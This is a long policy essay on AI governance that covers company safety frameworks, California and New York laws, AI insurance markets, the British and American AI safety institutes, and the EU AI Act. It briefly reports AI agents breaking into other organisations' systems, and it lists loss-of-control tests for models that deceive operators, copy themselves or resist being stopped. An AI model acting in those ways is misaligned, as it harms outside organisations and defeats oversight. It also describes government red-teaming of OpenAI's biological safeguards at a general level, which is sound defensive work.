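A voluntary promise lasts only if the company is willing to keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These four include the three companies with the best overall grades on the index. The article also reports that companies had reversed bans on military use.

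Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made their frameworks weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some of these revisions may have been sensible, because a threshold written before the relevant model exists can turn out to be badly designed. But without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a company was fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

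Amodei rejects a full stop because he believes that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That position is reasonable and resembles Schuett and colleagues' argument about democratic control, but it also lets a company ask for rules while it continues developing AI without them.

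The political scientist David Karpf doubts that even sincere executives can solve this problem. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's worries did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. The listing has since raised $81 billion. Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas evaluators invited by the company can't.

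### Making promises binding

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, including when they use models only internally. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained revisions. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

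The company still chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards it promises, and the state doesn't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether a model can go on sale. Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company can break a promise to pause when a model passes a certain test, but it can hardly break a statement that it "may consider" pausing. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, unless the regulator insists on detail.

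The $1 million fine is also small. If a promised month of testing would lose a developer $100 million in sales (an invented figure), it would save money by skipping the testing and paying the fine. The law is more likely to have its main effect through publicity, whistleblowers and lawsuits, because an employee or a victim can now cite a legal duty rather than a blog post.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations and is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. But developers still decide how much risk to accept and whether to release a model.

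The European Union gives developers somewhat less choice. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which then requires it to send officials a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. All three laws build on documents that companies first wrote voluntarily. This may be the most useful result of the Seoul promises, since legislators could see from the documents which duties at least some companies already considered practical.

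### Where voluntary practice spread

Companies adopted voluntary measures most widely for dangers they could name in advance and test for, mainly help with weapons and hacking. Most frameworks concentrate on these categories. Bengio and colleagues report extra safeguards against biological weapons. These are relatively cheap because very few paying customers want help with a pathogen. Any company would also suffer badly if its model contributed to an attack.

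Protection against theft spread much less, as far as outsiders can tell. This undermines some of the progress on hacking, because a thief doesn't have to keep the developer's safeguards. Most companies also scored close to zero for promising to look for dangers they had not already thought of.

Most frameworks offer research directions for loss of control instead of safeguards, partly because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable system. Goodwill alone would not supply those safeguards. But companies could contain and monitor the agents they already had, and the pauses of summer 2026 came only after some of those agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

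The frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't deal with the misleading chatbot or the biased hiring software. The 2023 commitments mentioned bias, but only as a subject for research by the companies that build the models. They didn't apply to the vendor that sells the hiring software or the employer that uses it.

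## What insurers will and will not cover

Insurers are more willing to cover misleading chatbots and biased hiring software than most other AI risks. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so if insurers offer cover at a price customers will pay, the market can probably handle much of the risk. If they refuse, victims or taxpayers bear the loss unless the state arranges something else.

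### How an insurer reduces risk

An insurer can charge careful customers less, require precautions, inspect whether customers take them, and exclude losses it doesn't want to pay for. American anaesthetists are a good example of how this can improve safety. After their malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, their professional society and insurers pooled claims records to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a major reason deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

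That report's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which provides AI insurance. Other contributors work for insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so many of them have a commercial interest in the market they recommend.

Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts this danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if companies were already taking too little care. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house protected. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers would have a reason to fund safety research that all of them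 could use. Trout did this research before joining AIUC.

Unlike negligence law, even a crude premium based only on how much AI a company runs makes the company pay more as it runs more. But insurers can also save money by paying for lawyers instead of safety. After some cyberattacks, they have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This lowers the cost of claims without preventing future attacks. Trout thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require disclosure and make liability clearer.

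### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers need losses to be measurable, mostly independent of one another, and limited in size. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ask whether losses are accidental and whether customers could afford the premium. The researchers have no financial interest in the insurers they study.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each run their own chatbot, and each has a 1% yearly chance of an error that costs $10,000 (the figures are invented). An insurer covering them all would expect about 100 errors a year, costing $1 million. If the errors are unrelated, the yearly total will almost always be between 70 and 130. A premium of $130 per business would cover the claims in nearly every year, leaving aside office costs.

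Now suppose all 10,000 chatbots use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it makes them all fail at once. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in claims in the other year. The insurer must therefore keep $100 million available every year. If holding that money costs 5% a year, it adds $500 to each premium, and few businesses would pay the resulting premium of about $600 to cover an average loss of $100.

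Insuring more businesses doesn't protect an insurer against a shared flaw. With 100,000 businesses, losses from unrelated errors become more predictable, usually staying within 10% of the average, but the shared flaw would now cost $1 billion.

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Most insurance policies were written before AI agents were a concern, and they neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in such policies in March 2026. Insurers had not priced this risk, and many didn't know how large it was.

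US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The figure comes from a report that the AI insurer Testudo helped produce, and the base is small, with just over 700 cases in total. The sums at stake have grown too. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented in 2022. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since brought wrongful death cases against AI companies.

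Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published forms for removing generative AI from general business cover. A year later, the insurance seller Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of insurers filing such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The broadest form excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

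Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for model errors and agent failures, and AIUC offers up to $50 million for AI agents. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These limits are ample for small losses, such as those from a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, but Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much.

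AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it also writes. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter, including tests for invented answers. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. AIUC has a reason to make certification easy because it both writes the standard and sells the policy. But its insurance business suffers if certified agents fail often, whereas Arthur Andersen had no comparable stake in the accuracy of the Enron accounts it audited.

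Insurers still have limited influence on safety. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes only initial signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover. The cover available also doesn't match the harm people report. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, in which deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent danger. Only three of the products they examined advertise cover for it, while seven cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Drift may go unreported, but insurers also seem to prefer losses they can define in a contract.

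Leung and colleagues rate bias as insurable if the customer has controls against it. Some insurers already ask employers to document such controls before covering employment claims. That requirement could improve hiring software, but insurers only care about discrimination if employers might have to pay for it, which depends on an agency or court enforcing the law.

Insurance is less useful against hackers. A hospital can insure itself against an attack, and its insurer may demand better security, but neither can control the attacker or the model's developer. Some researchers find that ransomware insurance has made ransomware more profitable, because insured victims can pay. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that AI agents have also made it harder to decide what counts as a hack.

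### Who would pay for a catastrophe

The shared flaw in the example is realistic, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Many applications can switch to a rival's model if one fails, which limits the damage from an outage but doesn't undo harm already done. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers the combined losses when one model's failure hits many insurers' customers at once.

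Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system could cost more than that. OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms.

The United States has faced this problem twice before. Electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection against ruinous claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism. Building projects stopped because banks required that cover for their loans. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop, a promise to pay part of the losses from a future attack. The table uses the backstop's terms as renewed in 2019.

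| | Nuclear accident | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays first** | Private insurers, about $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| **Pays next** | All reactor operators together, about $13 billion | Government 80% and insurers 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year |
| **Pays beyond that** | Government, if Congress votes the money | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

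Reactor operators pay into their shared layer of insurance only after an accident, so each has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the Price-Anderson Act also caps the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed copying the nuclear system for AI by assigning liability clearly and making insurance compulsory. Trout and colleagues now suggest that private insurers cover the first losses, followed by a mutual (a non-profit insurer owned jointly by the AI developers) and finally the government. The mutual could inspect its members and fund safety research, as nuclear operators' organisations do. Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Their investors earn high interest but lose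 their capital if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues say nobody has issued one for AI because there is no agreed event that would trigger it.

A mutual with half a dozen members can't spread risk widely, and Trout concedes that pooling works badly for catastrophes anyway. The mutual's main benefit would be giving developers a financial stake in each other's safety. But they might be lenient with each other, especially if every member wanted to release models quickly.

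Trout also argues that insurers can be good at estimating the risk of rare disasters. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. The estimate in a government report was one in 20,000. But reactors change far more slowly than AI models, so an estimate for AI could be out of date within months.

### Would a state guarantee make developers careless?

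A developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst losses has less reason to prevent them. Leung and colleagues compare six ways of covering a failure shared by many companies and rate a government backstop as the most prone to moral hazard. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism backstop a straight subsidy and acknowledge evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

Supporters of a formal government guarantee argue that AI developers already have an informal one for free. In a large enough disaster, the government would have to help the victims and might rescue the companies as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard", which arises if the government would respond to the disaster and considers the industry too important to let fail. With a formal guarantee, the government could at least charge developers a premium and require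 security measures in return. It could also share summary results from its classified tests to help private insurers set their prices.

The reply is persuasive only if the conditions are strict. For the $500 billion disaster used earlier, private layers as large as the nuclear ones would cover less than 3% of the damage. The $400 million safeguard, which halved a 1% yearly chance of disaster, would save the companies funding those layers about $68 million a year on average, so they would have no financial reason to insist on it. The government would save about $2.4 billion a year. It would therefore have to require the safeguard or charge developers without it much more. Either approach would need officials who could tell whether the safeguard worked. Trout's 2024 paper says that insurance can't fully substitute for regulation.

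### Buyers and investors

Large customers can refuse to buy unsafe products, and investors can examine a company's risks before funding it (due diligence). *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for using both alongside regulation.

Buyers have already won some protection. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers promise to cover customers' legal costs without limit to keep sales up. Leung and colleagues found narrower promises in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, mainly for claims over copyright and model outputs. These promises protect customers rather than third parties, and they don't show that the models became safer. A buyer who asks for a safety certificate may not learn much either. By some estimates, more than 500 British firms sell AI assurance, but few if any have accreditation from the national body.

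Tomei and colleagues describe investors' decisions with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × uncertainty of the return)

Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of $40 million. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 subtracts half the uncertainty from the expected return and values the project at $80 million. A safety measure that halves the uncertainty raises this to $90 million, so the investor would pay up to $10 million for it. Harm to strangers doesn't enter the calculation unless the company expects to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues add that investors become less averse to risk when enthusiasm for AI is high. If risk aversion fell to 0.1, the same safety measure would be worth only $2 million to the investor.

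## What safety institutes took on and what they dropped

Insurers and investors have little reason to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on strangers. In 2023, the British and American governments each set up an institute to test for dangers like this. Both governments gave their institutes a broad remit at first, then narrowed it in 2025. The changes are evidence of which risks officials think most need a public body.

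### The British institute

The British body was first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) planned tests in four areas:

- **Misuse**, including hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and large-scale disinformation.
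- **Effects on society**, such as biased outputs, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy.
- **Security**, meaning how well a system's safeguards and the protection of its weights stand up to attack.
- **Loss of control**, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it.

The UK government had already chosen to focus the summit it hosted that month on misuse and loss of control. It said it did not mean to minimise wider risks to society, and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

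In February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

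Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias. But much of its other work did continue. Loss of control stayed in the research programme, and the AI Security Institute has since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject close to disinformation.

### The American institute

The US government put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute's first tasks included developing standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-made content. In November 2024, it set up a task force of experts from several agencies to examine national security risks, so its emphasis was already shifting toward national security before Donald Trump returned to office.

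When the new administration threatened deep cuts to the institute's staff in early 2025, its defenders relied mainly on arguments other than national security. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that the institute coordinated work the whole industry needed to succeed. This is a public-goods argument, and it would justify studying bias as readily as studying weapons.

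In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable" risks, namely hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

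| Risk | UK institute | US institute | Reason officials gave for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named in 2023, now a priority | A priority since 2024 | Serious for security (UK), demonstrable (US) |
| Hacking | Named in 2023, now a priority | A priority since 2024 | The same |
| Loss of control | Named in 2023, still studied | Not named in the 2025 remit | None |
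| Bias | Named in 2023, dropped in 2025 | Fairness research dropped in 2025 in favour of reducing "ideological bias" | To focus on the most serious risks (UK), to remove political agendas (US) |
| Misinformation | Named in 2023, now mainly research on persuasion | Standards for AI-made content in 2023, not named in 2025 | None (UK), free speech (US) |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added as priorities in 2025 | Not named | They are crimes that AI makes easier |
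| Flaws in foreign models | Not named | Added in 2025 | Security and competition with China |

### Why governments test for weapons risks themselves

The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A tester can't judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous without knowing whether the advice would work and where people who try it usually fail. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret because it would help an attacker, and the answers to a good test are dangerous for the same reason.

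The law also restricts who can hold this knowledge. A company can't give classified material to staff without security clearances. In the United States, information about designing nuclear weapons can be secret as soon as someone creates it, even in a private office, so a developer that wrote its own realistic test might break the law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, that a model may have learned classified information and might leak it, but a company can't check for this without knowing what is classified.

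A separate argument for state testing is independence, because a developer loses sales if its own test shows that a model is too dangerous to release. The British government noted that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. It wanted a tester free of commercial pressure.

The need for secrecy is a good reason for the state to control who writes and runs the most sensitive tests, but it doesn't require every tester to be a civil servant. Thurnherr and colleagues found that independent groups could write many tests of biological and hacking risks, because those tests need no classified information. Governments can also clear private specialists to handle secrets.

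Public employment also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, which examines these companies. If the institute accepted similar support, it would fail the test of independence that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

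### A biological test from access to repair

OpenAI described one such evaluation in September 2025. The British institute had begun examining the company's safeguards against biological misuse that May, first in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and then in GPT-5.

OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models that would not refuse dangerous requests, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the internal policies behind them. With this access, testers can measure how much help a model could give without safeguards and how much of that help a determined user could get from the finished product. If they saw only the finished product, they might mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge and miss that someone who stole or tricked the model could still get the information.

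The testers then searched for ways around the safeguards. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports privately, because publishing a working method would have helped anyone who wanted to use it. OpenAI said some of the reports led it to change its software, its enforcement of usage policies and the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests.

The test clearly made the products safer. But the public account comes from the company, and outsiders can't tell what happened to the other reports or how much danger remained when the products went on sale.

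American tests work similarly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that specialists from across government can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides whether to make improvements. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

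### What the institutes cannot do

Both institutes depend on companies' cooperation. The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other parts of the US government have a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The EU's AI Office is unusual because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the act lets the European Commission order a model off the market.

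A government can block a model without giving its own testers much influence over the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor part when the Trump administration restricted and then reopened access to Anthropic's most capable models in 2026. CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and its staff seem to have tested it, but a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome.

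ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts CAISI with the US road safety agency, which runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it has stopped publishing the results and can't impose standards.

Advice can still change what companies do, especially if the adviser is good at finding faults. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence of how good each institute is at finding faults, because CAISI may have reported some that the companies left out. The British institute also has closer links with the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, for example, advises the prime minister on AI.

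The difference in resources may explain part of this. CAISI has about 30 staff, according to Gold, and the British institute has roughly three times as many. ABC News puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of $15 million, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute.

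Thirty people can do 360 person-months of work in a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing one model takes 40 to 400 person-months, so thirty people doing nothing else could audit nine models a year at the low end and not quite one at the high end. CAISI's 40 evaluations must therefore have been much narrower on average than the full audits in that estimate. That may be adequate if each evaluation covers only hacking or biology, but a narrow test can't show that a model is safe in general.

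Congress has considered giving CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis. As of July 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations. Writing its role into law would make CAISI harder for an administration to sideline, but as Transformer describes the bills, neither would let CAISI stop a model's release.

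### The restrictions of 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to their models before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the three companies had renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements to fit the administration's AI plan. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign.

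On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in a leading role. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Gold adds that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

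CAISI continued testing, but by November it still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. In April, the White House had removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Burns's successor left within months.

The White House also took closer control of the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both are possible, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice altered findings if CAISI published nothing.

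### How much to keep secret

The order to stop publishing came as officials grew more worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy has some value, since an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. Companies may also reveal more to a tester that will keep their weaknesses private.

Republican senator Ted Budd accepts the NSA's role and the need to protect national security but wants CAISI to publish as much as possible. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also cites CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI found serious security weaknesses in those models, which was useful to businesses deciding whether to adopt them.

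The DeepSeek example is strong because attackers can test a downloadable model themselves and no company can recall every copy. Keeping general findings about such a model secret mostly leaves its users uninformed. Delay is easier to justify when a company can still fix an unreleased model. Likewise, security researchers often tell a manufacturer about a software flaw first and publish after it is fixed.

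Secrecy also makes it harder to catch mistakes in the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the new classified process because no outsider with the right expertise can check it. The paper suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which are private bodies with secure facilities and long-standing government contracts. These centres could check the government's methods without making them public, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department would choose them and they already work for the agencies whose methods they would review.

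Trust in the government matters more when the public can't see the evidence. In June 2026, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* argued that the administration had undermined that trust by cutting agencies, taking contradictory positions on regulation and being open to outside interests. An institute could ease the problem by disclosing which kinds of risk it tested, whether it had enough access, whether it found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it, while keeping its test questions and methods of attack secret.

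### Was "security" only a label?

There is good evidence that politics influenced the new names. Kyle said the British institute's work would stay the same. A few days before the US change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. The draft name kept the word "safety", which the administration then removed.

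The American institute's second renaming had even less to do with risk than its first. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

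The case for the word "security" is that it describes the work only a state can do. This is mostly convincing for Britain. Testing AI for weapons risks may need classified knowledge. Tests involving child sexual abuse images need legal permission because making or possessing them is a crime. A university needs no special powers to test hiring software for bias, so an institute with about 90 staff has good reason to leave that work to others.

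State testing is a less natural fit for loss of control, because developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and the state has no secret information to draw on. The reasons for public testing here are that the state is independent of the developers and that anyone could be a victim. Britain kept loss of control in its institute's programme, but the American institute's 2025 remit didn't name it, although its consequences could be at least as serious as those of hacking.

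The American additions fit the defence poorly. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese model and look for flaws, and resisting foreign regulation is trade policy. The government also kept bias on its agenda, but replaced research on fairness with work on "ideological bias". The label was therefore more political in the United States than in Britain, though both institutes kept core work that suits a public body.

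India took a different approach, announcing an AI safety institute in January 2025 that would work through universities and other partners. The government programme behind it was already funding research on reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms, and later added deepfake detection. Little of this research requires access to state secrets, but it is a public good that companies tend to underfund. India also has less use for a British-style institute because the leading frontier developers are elsewhere.

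Dropping bias from an institute's remit doesn't mean the market can deal with it. The British and American institutes had no power to inspect an employer's hiring records or order compensation, so a rejected job applicant would have needed a regulator or a court whether or not the institutes covered bias.

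## Discrimination, fraud and harm to users: regulators, standards bodies and courts

Governments disagree more about discrimination, fraud and harm to users than about weapons, partly because they disagree about what counts as a harm. In the European Union, the rejected applicant will have a specialised AI regulator from December 2027. In the United States, the federal government thinks existing law protects her well enough and has gone to court against a state that wanted to do more.

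### The hiring software under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Most other uses carry few duties or none. For a shop's chatbot, for instance, the only requirement is to make clear that it is a machine.

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the high-risk list, along with systems that mark exams or score people's credit. A tool can be exempt if it does a narrow clerical job, such as putting CVs into a common format. But a tool that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so software that ranks applicants cannot be exempt.

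The vendor must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine its data for bias, document how the system works and build in automatic logs. It must also make the software appropriately accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint someone competent to supervise the software, and tell applicants that the software is in use. An applicant seriously harmed by a decision can ask the employer what part the software played, which gives her slightly more information than the rejection alone.

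These duties are broad. The Act doesn't specify how large a difference between older and younger applicants is too large, or what accuracy is "appropriate". The European Commission has asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to provide the detail. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a vendor that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume that the software meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. Vendors may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way. If the standards bodies produce nothing usable, the Commission can write specifications itself.

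The vendor also does its own inspection, with no outsider involved. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43*, it checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the law, and confirms that it designed the product as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and registers the software in an EU database.

An outside assessor, called a notified body, must check face recognition and other biometric systems if no official standard exists or the vendor has not fully applied it. Vendors of hiring software assess themselves even when there is no standard, using the Act's general wording. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring software if self-assessment works badly and there are enough assessors.

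Self-assessment is less worrying here than it would be for a weapons test, because outsiders can check the vendor's work with paired applications. The Act relies on national market surveillance authorities to see that this checking is done, and they can demand documents, order changes and take a product off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for smaller firms, it is the lower of the two. National equality bodies can obtain the records they need through the same authorities. If one company makes both the hiring software and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company instead. Independent employers who use the software usually stay under national supervision.

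### The 2026 delay

These rules were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them by 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than expected.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
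| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on tools that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
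| Older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

The delay shows a drawback of relying on private bodies for the law's details, since their lateness delayed the law. Until December 2027, applicants must rely on Europe's older discrimination and data protection laws, which apply to software.

The start date also leaves a loophole for high-risk software already on sale by then, which is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. Vendors can keep selling identical copies under the exemption, so they have a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. The exemption may not last long for software whose underlying model changes every few months, but somebody will have to decide which changes are significant.

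The same amendment made the law on sexual images stricter. It bans tools meant for making realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as general image tools that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Market pressure doesn't protect the people pictured, because the paying customer wants the output that hurts them. Legislators didn't need a technical standard before deciding what was unacceptable, and they left companies to choose the safeguards.

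### Are choices about fairness technical?

The case for standards bodies is that their committees include people who build and test these systems and know what can be measured. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes standards as a way of turning legal requirements into concrete processes. This most helps small vendors without a legal department, who also get one European interpretation of the requirements instead of a different one in each of 27 countries.

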